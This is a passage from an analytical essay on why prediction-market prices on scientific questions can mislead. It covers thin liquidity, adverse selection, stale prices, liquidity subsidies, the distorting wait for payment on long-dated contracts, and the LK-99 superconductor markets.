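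b × ln((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁))

With b = $100, this is 100 × ln(0.95/0.50), or about $64. The trader gets 294 Yes contracts at an average of 22 cents each, and the market then shows a 50% chance.

If 5% was right, a second trader can profit by buying 294 No contracts, which brings the price back to 5%. The contracts cost 100 × ln(0.50/0.05), or about $230. The trader has a 95% chance of collecting $294, for a profit of $64, and a 5% chance of losing the $230. The expected gain is about $49, all of it from the first trader. The sponsor loses nothing, because the two traders together have paid in $294 and one of them will collect $294.

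It takes $64 to create the error and $230 to remove it, even though both traders buy the same number of contracts. Correcting an overpriced long shot requires buying No at a high price, which ties up a lot of money for a small profit on each contract.

Traders earn far less by correcting smaller errors. The next table shows how much a trader can expect to gain by moving the price to 5% from various starting points, if the true chance is 5%.

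| Price before correction | Money tied up, b = $100 | Expected gain, b = $100 | Money tied up, b = $10,000 | Expected gain, b = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $18 | $0.09 | $1,823 | $9 |
| 10% | $69 | $1.67 | $6,931 | $167 |
| 20% | $139 | $9.39 | $13,863 | $939 |
| 50% | $230 | $49 | $23,026 | $4,946 |

If the true chance is 5% and the price is 10%, a trader who corrects the price expects to earn only $1.67 when the subsidy parameter b is $100, less than a specialist would charge for ten minutes' work. The reward grows in proportion to b, so *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that b should measure how important the question is. To offer someone $1,000 for correcting 10% to 5%, a sponsor would need to set b at about $60,000 and would risk losing up to $41,000 in a market that opened at 50%. The essay also points out that the sponsor pays for information that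 everyone else can read for free.

Order books have no b, but the same limit applies. Suppose a mathematician had been confident in April that the July FrontierMath contract was worth 20 cents, and the bid of 51 cents was for 100 contracts. Selling all 100 would have earned an expected $31. Each further sale would have earned less because the next bids were lower.

### How informed traders scare off market makers

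On an order book, a market maker hopes to buy Yes from one person at 48 cents, sell it to another at 52 and keep the difference. This works as long as people trade for reasons unrelated to the outcome. But someone who knows the event will happen only buys Yes, which leaves the market maker holding No contracts that will be worthless. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the people most eager to accept an offer tend to be those who know it is mispriced.

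Market makers can protect themselves with a wider spread, which everyone pays. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, work out how wide it has to be. Suppose that a share a of the buyers know the event will happen, the price is P cents, and the market maker holds every contract until it pays. Each sale to an informed buyer costs the market maker 100 − P cents. To break even from the spread alone, the half-spread, which is the markup on each contract, has to be at least

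a × (100 − P)

If a fifth of the buyers are informed and the price is 50 cents, the half-spread must be 10 cents and the full spread 20. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) likewise derives a spread that rises linearly with the share of informed traders. In science, informed traders are usually less than certain of the outcome. If they know only that the true chance is 80%, they cost the market maker an average of 30 cents a contract instead of 50, and a 12-cent spread is enough.

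A wide spread then discourages specialists too. An informed trader does not trade when their advantage is smaller than the cost of crossing the spread, a point that *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) traces to early work on market making. People who know only a little more than the price reflects drop out, and those who remain are more likely to know the answer outright. The market maker therefore has reason to widen the spread again or leave.

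Questions about AI and mathematics are especially exposed to insider trading. Employees of an AI company may know that their model has solved a FrontierMath problem weeks before anyone else. An outsider who offers to sell Yes at 60 cents has no defence against these employees, and can't expect enough casual bettors to make up the loss.

Elsewhere on Kalshi, casual bettors do make up for what market makers lose to informed traders. Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million trades and compared questions about a single company or person, where insiders are most likely, with questions about broader subjects such as share indices and inflation. Trades moved prices more on the first kind, a sign that more of them came from informed people. Half-spreads averaged only about 3 cents, which at a price of 50 cents would cover market makers' losses if about 6% of traders were informed. Yet market makers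 earned 1.91 cents per contract on these questions, compared with 0.82 cents on the others, because most other traders overpaid for Yes.

One contract was on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. Bezos's stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and members of the fraternity bet on No. Market makers lost money to them but still finished $29,274 ahead because they won more from the traders who bought Yes.

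This makes it less likely that informed traders alone explain why scientific contracts are thinly traded. The size of the crowd matters at least as much. Traders exchanged 888,006 Bezos contracts in a week, whereas all three FrontierMath contracts together had attracted about $21,000 by June. Even among Kalshi's markets on a single company or person, market makers earned a total of $4.48 on the median market, which gives them little financial reason to research a technical subject such as Hadamard matrices.

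In the simulations in *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), market makers generally did better as the proportion of informed traders rose. When few traders were informed, the price could move far from the contract's true value and then reverse sharply, leaving market makers with positions they couldn't sell in time. A market on a specialist question with three knowledgeable traders and many who have only read the headlines resembles this case, but a simulation can't show how common it is on real exchanges.

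### Jumps, stale prices and errors not worth correcting

A jump on a small order is the easiest distortion to recognise. The price moves a long way on a few dollars with no news, and often moves back after another small order. Market depth is a good check, because a move that $50 would undo deserves no more attention than one person's $50 opinion. Someone who wants to influence public opinion can push a thin price just as easily as someone who is mistaken.

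Thin trading can also leave a price stale. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) defines a stale price as one that does not change despite public news that should plausibly affect the probability. On an order book, an old offer can remain until the first person to read the news accepts it. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that market makers can revise or cancel their offers when something happens. An LMSR market maker cannot do this because its formula responds only to trades, so its price stays at the old level until somebody spends money to move it.

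Cancelled offers can make the displayed probability less accurate. When news breaks and market makers withdraw, the spread widens. Once it exceeds 10 cents, Polymarket's site shows the last traded price instead of the midpoint. That price may predate the news, so readers may see a probability at which nobody is still willing to trade.

The price of a contract with a deadline can become outdated even without news, because the time left keeps shrinking. The July FrontierMath contract cost 40 cents on 27 March, with 96 days to go, and 35 cents on 3 June, with 28 days to go. If a solution had been equally likely on any day and traders had learned nothing new, the price should have fallen to about 14 cents. Either traders had come to think a solution was about three times as likely on any given day as they had believed in March, or they had not fully adjusted the price for the time that had passed.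 AI was improving quickly, so the first explanation is possible. The contract had drawn $131 of trading in the previous day, so somebody was still paying attention, but that is too little trading to show which explanation is right.

A price can stay slightly wrong because traders would lose money correcting it. Kalshi charges between 0.07 and 1.75 cents per contract to people who accept an existing offer, according to Bartlett and O'Hara. With a bid of 51 cents, an ask of 60 and the maximum fee, a trader can expect to profit from buying Yes only if they think the chance is above 61.75%, and from buying No only if they think it is below 49.25%. If everyone's estimate falls within that 12.5-point range, nobody has a reason to accept either offer.

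The cost of research and of locking up money until the contract pays widens that range further. A careful reader of the April quote would therefore have put the chance at roughly 50% to 60%, and treated even that as the view of very few people. Forecasts of 55% and 58% for the same event were indistinguishable on this market.

These faults need different remedies. More depth makes jumps smaller and corrections more rewarding, but it doesn't fix a stale price if no one is watching the market. With an LMSR, more depth can make staleness worse, since the first person to react to the news needs more money to move the price to where it should be.

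### What more liquidity costs

A sponsor who pays for a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) has to choose b, which sets how far a given trade moves the price, before knowing who will trade. Suppose the market opens at 50% and the first trader spends $20 on No. If b is $10, the price of Yes drops to 7%. If b is $1,000, it drops only to 49%. The small b is better if the trader is an expert, because the price should then move a lot, but not if the trader is guessing.

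*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, 2017) analyses the choice of the liquidity parameter b by splitting the error in a price into three parts. Sampling error comes from the traders' imperfect knowledge and shrinks as more of them take part. Convergence error arises because the price may still be moving when someone reads it. Market-maker bias is the error introduced by the automated market maker. A small b increases convergence error because each trade moves the price a long way towards the latest trader's opinion, but a large b increases the bias because traders who have limited money or are averse to risk stop trading before the price reaches their own estimate. On a question with five traders, there may be no value of b that keeps both convergence error and bias small.

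Changing the formula doesn't remove the expense. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) proves that, for a given maximum loss, no automated market maker can offer more liquidity than another at every price. One that offers more near 50% must offer less elsewhere, such as near 0 or 100%. Sponsors of long-shot questions who are confident that the price will stay near the extremes can choose a formula that offers more liquidity there.

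The large exchanges mostly rely on order books for this. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later replaced it with an order book. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a subsidised automated market maker is worth its cost when there are few people to trade with, and that an order book makes it unnecessary once enough traders arrive. Election and sports contracts have attracted enough traders, but scientific contracts, which use the same order books, have not.

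Exchanges can instead pay people to post offers. Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* offers rewards of $1 to $1,000 per market per day. Once a second, Kalshi checks the order book and scores each offer by its size and its distance from a reference price near the best bid. It ignores any second in which either side of the book falls short of a target depth, and reduces the total payment in proportion. A trader who earns a fifth of the total score receives $16 if the reward is $100 and both sides meet the target 80% of the time.

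Under Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program*, firms with a market-maker agreement can bid in an auction by naming the lowest reward they would accept for keeping offers in place. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* pay for offers close to the midpoint if they meet a minimum size and stay within a maximum spread.

Such rewards are expensive relative to the amount traded on a scientific question. A reward of $20 a day on the July FrontierMath contract, from 27 March until its deadline, would have totalled $1,920, more than a fifth of all the money traded in it by early June. Traders earn these rewards for posting offers, whether or not the price is accurate. A trader can collect Polymarket's reward by quoting 2 cents either side of a stale midpoint, which makes the spread look healthy even though nobody has checked the probability.

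Rewards for trading, rather than for posting offers, create a further problem because a trader can collect them by trading with another account he or she controls, a practice called wash trading. *CFTC Says Some Prediction Market Incentive Programs Are ‘Substantially Deficient’* (O'Boyle, 2026) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned exchanges in an August 2026 letter that some of their programmes could encourage wash trading. *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026) interprets the letter as a sign of closer scrutiny of market-maker and liquidity programmes as well.

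Wash trading makes a thin market look busy. Dubach looked for the simplest forms on Polymarket, such as the same account on both sides of a trade, and found that they made up about 1% of trading in the median market and 22% in the worst. The test would have missed more elaborate schemes. High volume is therefore an unreliable sign that many people have examined a price.

Combining related contracts can reduce the subsidy a sponsor needs to provide. Hanson showed that a sponsor who pays for LMSR markets on several events can extend them to every combination of those events at no extra subsidy. When the questions overlap, a combined market can cost less than separate ones. The three FrontierMath deadlines divide the future into four possibilities: a solution before July, between July and September, between October and December, or later or never. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*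 (2008) gives the sponsor's maximum loss as b × ln n when a market opens with n equally likely outcomes. With b = $100, the sponsor could lose up to $139 on one market over all four possibilities, compared with $208 on three separate Yes-or-No markets.

Each trade also updates the prices for all the deadlines. Starting from the March prices, raising the July contract from 40% to 50% would automatically raise the October contract from 71% to about 76% and the January one from 73% to 77.5%. On an order book, other traders would have to notice the change and trade the October and January contracts.

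The difficulty is computing power, because the number of combinations doubles with every Yes-or-No question added. Hanson acknowledges that updating all the prices can become intractable. *LOPMM* (2026) counted 11.4 million trades in Kalshi's combos in one week, spread over 5.76 million combinations, or about two trades each. It proposes running the market maker only on combinations of a few events, where most of the trading takes place. In simulations, this cost the sponsor little more than running the basic markets alone.

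Three deadlines are too few to cause that difficulty. Linking the contracts would guarantee that a contract with a later deadline never cost less than one with an earlier deadline, but the March prices already met that condition. The odd 2% for October to December would have remained until someone who found it implausible traded on that view.

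## How the wait for payment distorts long-dated prices

A contract that pays out years from now can have a misleading price even if it has many traders and a deep order book. Both sides put up their money at the start, and the exchange holds it until settlement. Anyone who trades to correct the price therefore gives up what that money could have earned elsewhere.

### The band in which nobody gains by correcting the price

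Suppose a trader knows that the true chance of an event is q. The contract settles in T years, and the trader could earn a yearly return r on other investments. Over the wait, p dollars invested elsewhere would grow to p × (1 + r)^T. A Yes contract costs p and pays q on average, so buying it beats the alternative only if

p < q / (1 + r)^T

A No contract costs 1 − p and pays 1 − q on average. Buying it is worthwhile only if

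p > 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T

At any price between these two limits, the trader does better not to trade, even knowing that the price is wrong. The table gives the limits for a required return of 5% a year.

| Years to settlement | True chance 1% | True chance 50% | True chance 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 6% | 48% to 52% | 86% to 90% |
| 2 | 0.9% to 10% | 45% to 55% | 82% to 91% |
| 5 | 0.8% to 22% | 39% to 61% | 71% to 92% |
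| 9 | 0.6% to 36% | 32% to 68% | 58% to 94% |

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, but a market that settles in five years prices it at 20%. A No contract costs 80 cents and pays 99 cents on average. That is a return of 4.4% a year, so a trader who wants 5% a year will not buy it.

The band is 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T wide for every q, but nearly all of it lies above the true chance for an unlikely event and below it for a likely one. A near-impossible event can therefore trade at 10% or more, and a likely one can be priced as if it were doubtful. The formulas give only limits, though, and the price of the 1% event reaches 20% only if somebody is willing to overpay for Yes.

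Many scientific contracts are bets on whether something will happen before a deadline, and they settle early if it does. Buyers of Yes then wait less time than buyers of No. Suppose a proof has a 90% chance of arriving within nine years and, if it does arrive, will come after four. The lower limit is then 74%, rather than the 58% that would apply if Yes buyers had to wait all nine years. The upper limit does not change, because a No contract cannot pay until the deadline has passed. Prices of deadline contracts are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

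The wait for payment cannot explain the November jump in the price of the "P versus NP before 2028" contract. With about 13 months to go, a contract with a true chance of 5% could trade at up to 10%, well short of 50%.

### Interest and fees

An exchange can narrow the band by paying interest on the money it holds. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to eligible US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250. Kalshi can change the rate at any time; it was 4.05% when Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design* announced the scheme.

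A trader who needs a 5% annual return and receives 3.5% interest while waiting behaves roughly like one who needs 1.5% and receives no interest. For the 1% event five years away, the upper limit on the price drops from 22% to about 8%. For the 90% event nine years away, the lower limit rises from 58% to nearly 80%.

Kalshi's price for a Millennium Prize award before 2035 is 58%, with about eight years to run. If Kalshi paid no interest on positions, a trader who needs 5% a year would bet against the award only if they put the chance below about 38%. With interest at the current rate, they would bet against it if they put the chance below about 53%.

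Polymarket pays 4% a year on only 13 listed political questions, including the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin will leave office before 2027. Its stated aim is to keep long-term prices accurate. None of the 13 questions is scientific, so someone who bets against a quantum computer breaking Bitcoin earns nothing while waiting.

Fees widen the band slightly. Both exchanges charge anyone who accepts an existing offer a percentage of p × (1 − p) per contract. River Markets gives Kalshi's rate as 7%. Kalshi charges nothing at settlement. Polymarket charged 4% on technology contracts and nothing on geopolitical ones until 20 November 2026, when it was due to change its fees.

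Buying No when Yes stands at 22% costs 1.2 cents in fees on Kalshi. That fee raises the upper limit for the 1% event by little more than a point, whereas a five-year wait without interest raises it by 21 points. On a contract with a month to run, the fee has the larger effect, because a month's wait at 5% a year adds only 0.4 points.

### Calibration by time to settlement

Real traders disagree about q, and Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out how the wait then affects the price. Suppose traders want to gain 10% by settlement and Yes costs 80 cents. People who put the chance between 78% and 88% stay out. Most of that range is above the price, so the market loses more buyers of Yes than buyers of No, and the price falls. At a price of 20 cents, people who put the chance between 12% and 22% stay out, so the market loses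 mostly buyers of No and the price rises. As long as opinions cluster around one value, the wait pushes prices towards 50%.

Page and Clemen tested this on 1,787 markets from Intrade, most of them open for months. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. The errors were larger when settlement was more than 100 days away.

The errors were also too large for ordinary interest rates to explain. The average market lasted 205 days. Even if every trader had waited that long, they would have had to demand a return of about 11% a year to ignore the error at 20 cents and 17% to ignore the one at 80 cents.

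Page and Clemen think bettors may well demand such returns. A skilled trader who expects to make 2% on each bet, and could place five bets in the time one long contract takes, gives up about 10% by holding the long contract. They also tested a simple rule on the later half of the data, buying Yes when its price was above 50 cents and No when it was below. The rule returned 9.55% on average, but a trader who discounted future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing from it.

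Newer data show the same pattern. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* measures calibration on Kalshi with a slope, which is 1 when prices match how often events happen and above 1 when prices are too close to 50%. The average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before settlement and 1.32 more than a month before. If prices have no general tilt towards Yes or No, a slope of 1.32 means that events priced at 80% happen about 86% of the time and events priced at 20% about 14%. These figures are close to those from Intrade.

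It is harder to say how much worse prices get over several years, because the study's longest category groups six-week contracts with three-year ones. The study also excludes trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, and a contract on an improbable discovery can trade below 5 cents the whole time it is open.

Strelioff (2018) found that PredictIt also overpriced unlikely events and underpriced likely ones, but particularly near settlement. A long wait for payment cannot have caused a bias that was strongest when the wait was nearly over. However, many of the contracts belonged to the same markets, so their errors were not independent.

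### Other explanations of the favourite-longshot bias

Economists call this pattern, in which long shots cost too much and favourites too little, the favourite-longshot bias. The name comes from horse racing, where they first documented it. They had several explanations for the bias long before anyone studied the effect of the wait for payment.

Some bettors overestimate small probabilities. Others judge them correctly but pay extra for a small chance of a large win because they enjoy it, as people do with lottery tickets. People may also start by assuming that every listed outcome is equally likely and adjust too little. In a contest with ten candidates, this mistake raises the price of the weakest.

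The bias can arise even if traders' estimates are right on average. In Manski's model, for example, the price settles closer to 50% than the median trader's estimate is. Risk aversion can have a similar effect, but Page and Clemen judge that effect too small to matter at typical levels of risk aversion.

Timing helps to separate these explanations. A trader who misjudges a 5% chance a year before settlement should also misjudge it an hour before, so the slope of 0.99 in Kalshi's last hour is evidence that misjudgement is not the only cause. That slope is consistent with the wait for payment distorting earlier prices, but also with the simpler explanation that traders know more near the end and make fewer mistakes of every kind. Page and Clemen concede that they cannot rule this out with their data.

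The slope for political contracts on Kalshi was 1.73 when settlement was more than a month away and 1.83 when it was between two days and a week away. Traders need little compensation for waiting a week, so something else must be distorting those prices. For a scientific contract with years to run, the wait alone is enough to produce a large error.

### The price of an impossible event

A contract on an event that nearly every trader considers impossible shows the effect of the wait almost in isolation. Polymarket has one on whether Jesus Christ will return by the end of the year. According to *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025), traders bet over $100,000 on the 2025 version in its first three days, and the price reached 5% before settling at 3%. A trader could have earned about $13,000 by pushing the price down to 1%, but would have had to lock up more than $1 million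 until the end of the year. With nine months left and a required return of 5%, the formula gives a price of up to 3.6% for an event with no chance of happening.

This explains why nobody pushed the price lower, but not why anyone paid 3 cents for Yes. The essay's preferred explanation is that buyers were betting on the price of Yes rising later in the year, when people who hold No will want their money back for more exciting bets and will sell at a discount. The essay describes three other explanations as less likely: that the buyers sincerely believed in Yes, were betting on a mistaken settlement or were buying as a joke.

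The price of a Yes contract on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky rose from about 0.3 cents a week before the 2024 election to about 1.5 cents on election day, because people who had bet against her there needed cash for other contracts.

Commenters on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* give another reason, which is that Polymarket rewards traders for posting offers. When the midpoint is below 10 cents, traders must post offers on both sides to collect the rewards, so they can profit from bidding for Yes even on something impossible.

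Betting No on Christ's return turned out to be a reasonable investment. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reported that traders had put $3.3 million into the contract over the year. According to Coinlive, traders who bought No at the April peak earned the 5.5%.

The next year's contract had far more trading but much the same price. In March 2026, Polyguana's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* listed it at 4 cents with 290 days to go, after $43.8 million of trading. At that price, buying No returned about 5.3% a year. According to PBS's *What Prediction Markets Don't Want You to Know*, insiders call the contract the "Jesus bond" because it pays about as much interest as US government debt. CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* later recorded a price of 2.1%. The price could fall without any news because less of the wait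 remained.

Thin trading cannot be the cause here, and more volume would not have helped. When a market has most of a year to run, a price of 3% or 4% is compatible with a chance of zero. Polymarket's 3% for a quantum computer breaking Bitcoin by the end of 2026 may have reflected little more than the wait for payment. The wait cannot fully explain the 16% for the end of 2027, because at an annual return of 5%, a wait of under two years can raise the price of an impossible event to 9% at most.

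### Interest, loans and shorter contracts

Paying interest on stakes addresses the cause directly and can in principle remove the distortion completely. One commenter on the Jesus essay got the same result by letting the prices of Yes and No add up to less than $1. If money earns 5% a year, a dollar due in five years is worth 78 cents today. For an event with a 1% chance, Yes would cost 0.8 cents and No 77.6, and dividing the Yes price by the total gives 1%. The exchange would invest the 78 cents and have a dollar to pay out after five years.

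Both versions work only if the interest rate is high enough to attract the traders who would correct the price. Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000, but its long-dated prices were still biased. This may be partly because only large accounts earned interest. Page and Clemen also suggest that good traders expect to earn far more than bank interest by betting their money again. Kalshi's 3.5% is enough for someone who would otherwise hold government bonds, but a trader who can make 15% a year on short contracts still has no reason to trade one that settles in 2035.

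Loans against positions would suit that trader better, since they free most of the stake for other bets. Manifold has tried them with points, so a default costs nobody any money. *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Kalshi asked its regulator in September 2026 for permission to offer something similar with dollars, excluding contracts on sport, culture and which words a speaker will use. *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that only a few large traders would qualify.

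Lending is risky when a price can jump overnight. Suppose a trader buys No at 90 cents with 10 cents of their own money and 80 borrowed. If a proof appears the next morning, the No contract is worthless and the trader owes 80 cents against no collateral. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could come with so little warning that a lender would have no time to demand more money. Lenders who understand this risk will charge for it, which restores part of the band that the loan was meant to remove.

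Traders could also post collateral that earns interest. Kalshi's clearing house, which holds traders' money, has set up a framework for accepting US government debt, according to *Kalshi Klear to accept US Treasuries as initial margin* (Srinivasan, 2026). The article links this change to planned futures on individual companies' shares, so the change may do little for contracts on science.

Shorter contracts mostly avoid the problem without changing the exchange. At 5% a year, the band for a three-month contract is only 1.2 points wide. A sponsor could ask whether next spring's trial of a drug will meet its main goal, instead of whether the drug will win approval by 2033. Traders get their money back sooner, and forecasters build a record that shows which of them are accurate.

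But forecasting the short-term question answers only part of the long-term one. If the market gives the trial a 60% chance of success and approval is 50% likely after a success, the chance of approval by that route is 30%. The 50% estimate has to come from outside that market.

In mathematics, that missing number can be all that people disagree about. A contract on the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have settled and paid its traders promptly in October 2026, when AI refuted the hypothesis, but it would not have shown how much more likely P = NP had become.

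## Trading to resell, to sway the price or on inside knowledge

A trader who does not want to wait years for a contract to pay out can sell it earlier. The profit then depends on what the buyer will pay, and the event matters only as far as that buyer cares about it.

### Betting on the next price

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average choice of all the entrants. Sensible entrants therefore ignore their own taste and try to guess which faces the others will pick, while the others do the same.

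A prediction market has an anchor that the competition lacks, because the contract eventually pays $1 or nothing. How firmly this holds the price depends on how soon it happens. Suppose a trader plans to sell a Yes contract in a week. Let s be the chance that it settles before then, q the chance that it pays if it does, and m the price the trader otherwise expects to get. To this trader the contract is worth

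s × q + (1 − s) × m

Suppose q is 5% and the trader expects an exciting press conference to raise the price to 25 cents. The contract is worth 7 cents to the trader if it has a 90% chance of settling within the week. If that chance is 1%, the contract is worth 24.8 cents, and q has almost no effect on its value.

A sceptic has little reason to bet against traders who buy to resell. If settlement is five years away, buying No at 80 cents returns about 3.5% a year on average, while a trader who buys Yes at 20 cents and sells at 25 cents a week later makes 25%.

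Doubt about the settlement date has the same effect. A Polymarket contract on a superconductor claim from January 2024 could settle only after experts reached a definitive consensus, so holders could not know when it would pay out. It still drew 1,290 traders and $460,000 of trading, according to Struct, a site that records Polymarket trades.

Skill at this kind of trading can look like skill at forecasting. *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) drew on the runner-up's account of how the leaders won a play-money tournament with 999 entrants, run by two American think tanks. The leaders favoured markets that would settle soon, so they could reinvest their winnings. They also tried to guess whether a rival who had lost money would double the bet or sell, since that decided which way the price would go next. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, where the piece appeared, thought the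 winners were probably brilliant but had used only some of that brilliance to predict events.

In August 2023, Polymarket had a contract on whether LK-99, a material its discoverers said was a superconductor, would prove real. A second contract, very similar to Keynes's competition, paid if the average Yes price of the first was between 15 and 65 cents on 6 August. Traders could bet on the second contract without having an opinion on superconductors. Seventy-seven traders did so, trading about $201,000 in total, according to Struct.

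The side bet also gave its holders a reason to trade in the main market just to keep the price inside the band. The rules made that harder by requiring the price to be recorded at a random moment in each of 144 ten-minute intervals, so pushing the price for an hour would have affected only six readings.

### LK-99: the prices and the traders

In late July 2023 a South Korean team released two papers on LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, claiming it conducted electricity without resistance at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 127°C. Every known superconductor has to be very cold to work at ordinary pressure.

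*Room Temperature, Ambient Pressure Superconductivity* (2023), a forum thread that followed the story day by day, reproduces the chemist Derek Lowe's first assessment, from 26 July. Lowe expected other laboratories to confirm or refute the claim very quickly because the recipe looked simple. He also pointed out that all earlier claims of this kind had failed.

Markets opened within days. On 31 July the prices on two of the largest were within a point of each other, and Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* took this as a sign that the markets were working properly. Two pieces of apparently good news followed. Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculated that LK-99 should have "flat bands", a feature of its electrons' energy levels that is common in high-temperature superconductors. On 1 August researchers at Huazhong University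 in China released a video of a flake partly levitating over a magnet.

According to *My current LK99 questions* (Yudkowsky, 2023), the price jumped as soon as an enthusiast presented Griffin's result on Twitter as strong evidence, and crashed after others had examined it. Griffin had cautioned in the paper that the promising features appeared only if copper replaced lead at one particular site in the crystal, and that copper would more readily settle at another.

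| Date | Market or forecast | Chance of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2023 | Metaculus, first replication attempt only | 10% |
| Peak, probably in early August | Manifold | 40s |
| Peak, probably in early August | Polymarket and Kalshi | 40s to 50s |
| About 4 August | Polymarket | 26% |
| 28 August | The markets generally | 5% to 10% |
| 29 August | Manifold | 5% |
| 2 January 2025 | Manifold | Settled No |

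Saleem reported the 26% in *The Quest For Ideal Superconductor*, when traders had bet just over $1 million on Polymarket. By the end of August, the largest Manifold market had more than 5,000 traders and 40,000 trades (Manifold, *Will there be a popular market on a new claimed superconductor*, 2023). When it settled, it had 6,600 traders, and its most successful trader had won 281,600 points (Manifold, *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?*, 2023). A real-money contract on Kalshi, *Room-temp superconductor validated in 2024?*, drew $288,832 of trading and also settled No.

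Astral Codex Ten found that on Manifold, the largest bets on No came from superforecasters, people on the site's leaderboards and two of its founders, while the largest bets on Yes came from people with no such record. A Manifold employee commented on The Intrinsic Perspective, neuroscientist Erik Hoel's newsletter, that Yes traders outnumbered No traders two to one, but that each No trader had put in about three times as much.

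In Manski's model, where the price equals the share of the money on Yes, those figures give 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%. With equal stakes it would have been 67%. Manifold sets its prices by formula, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the sceptics were already holding the price down a long way. (The employee said the price stayed "well below 40%", which may be true of most of the period but does not fit the peak.)

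The sceptics may also have traded on grounds other than physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the big No bettors, wrote that he at first bet for nontechnical reasons and on his reading of market sentiment, and studied the evidence only afterwards.

### Was 40% wrong at the time?

Hoel thought that LK-99 had exposed a basic fault in prediction markets. In replies to readers of The Intrinsic Perspective, he argued that the price had followed excitement on Twitter and that the market got worse as more people joined. An earlier and smaller market, on a superconductor paper in *Nature*, had done better. When told that these markets just needed more liquidity, he asked how much would be enough.

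Defenders replied that the system had worked, because people who bet on the hype lost their money, sceptics made a large profit within a couple of weeks, and the price came down. One commenter added that the case looks clear only in hindsight, since many experts had found the claim so plausible that laboratories all over China raced to replicate it.

Several people with doctorates in the field answered Yudkowsky's questions at the time, which leaves a partial record of what specialists thought. An experimentalist in condensed-matter physics wrote that a badly connected wire can mimic almost anything, including the drop in resistance that the Koreans had measured, and that the levitation was better evidence for an ordinary material that magnets repel strongly than for a superconductor. The same person then added that one set of magnetic measurements, if correct, was close to impossible without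 superconductivity, but later said that a calibration error could explain it. A specialist in simulations said that calculations like Griffin's give similar results for many materials that superconduct only at about 20 degrees above absolute zero, so her result was evidence in favour, "but very weak".

None of them gave a probability. They were sceptical but not dismissive, as was the Korean society for superconductivity, which called the evidence "insufficient".

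Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery of room-temperature* (2023) stood at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. A chance of 40% is odds of 2 to 3, so to justify the rise, the news in between has to be six times as likely if LK-99 is a superconductor as if it isn't. The Metaculus question was stricter because it counted only the first attempt. If we start from 15% to allow for that, the news still has to be nearly four times as likely. News that is twice as likely raises 10% to 18% and 15% to 26%, and even that ratio is generous for evidence that a specialist calls very weak.

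So a price in the 40s was probably too high, by perhaps 15 or 20 points, and the price of 26% on 4 August was defensible. The material's failure is only weak evidence for this, because an event with a 40% chance is more likely than not to fail to happen. The wait for payment can't explain an error that large. Polymarket's contract ran to the end of 2023, and over five months a trader who wants a return of 5% a year will leave only errors of up to about two points uncorrected.

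Sceptics did make money, as the defenders say, but profits as small as Alexander's don't bring in enough people quickly enough. He agreed with Hoel that the markets had been "dumb", but bet only $100 on Kalshi, because moving more money into his account took too long, and made $30. The fall in the price also doesn't show that traders corrected it. The price fell as laboratories reported failures and traced the material's odd behaviour to an impurity, copper sulphide, and any market would have fallen on that news. The better probability available on 28 August came too late for someone who needed one on 2 August.

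Hoel's stronger claim, that more traders make a price worse, doesn't follow from this case. The crowd arrived because the news was exciting, and that news would have raised the price in a small market too. The similar prices in the two big markets on 31 July are also weak evidence that either price was right. Their traders were reading the same posts and could see each other's prices, so they could easily share the same error.

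### Trades meant to move the price

Saleem also suspected that someone who owned shares in the Korean companies then soaring on hopes for LK-99 could have pushed up the Polymarket "probability" to keep the excitement going, since the contract had only about $1 million in it. *Betting Market Heats Up Over Room-Temperature Superconductor* (Bry, 2023) reports that shares in American Superconductor, which had little connection with the discovery beyond its name, rose about 66% in a month. Nobody has produced evidence that shareholders did this, but economists have tested whether this kind of manipulation works.

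Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested price manipulation in the laboratory in 2006. Their volunteers traded an asset worth 0, 40 or 100. Each had a clue that ruled out one of the wrong values, so the clues together revealed the right one. In some sessions, half the traders also earned a bonus for higher prices. These traders bid more, but prices were no less accurate, because the others allowed for the bias when deciding which offers to accept. Hanson and Oprea later argued that a manipulator can even make a price more accurate, as noise traders can, because the money a manipulator is willing to lose attracts better-informed traders. But in a 2013 laboratory study, Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter found that manipulators with enough money could ruin a market's accuracy.

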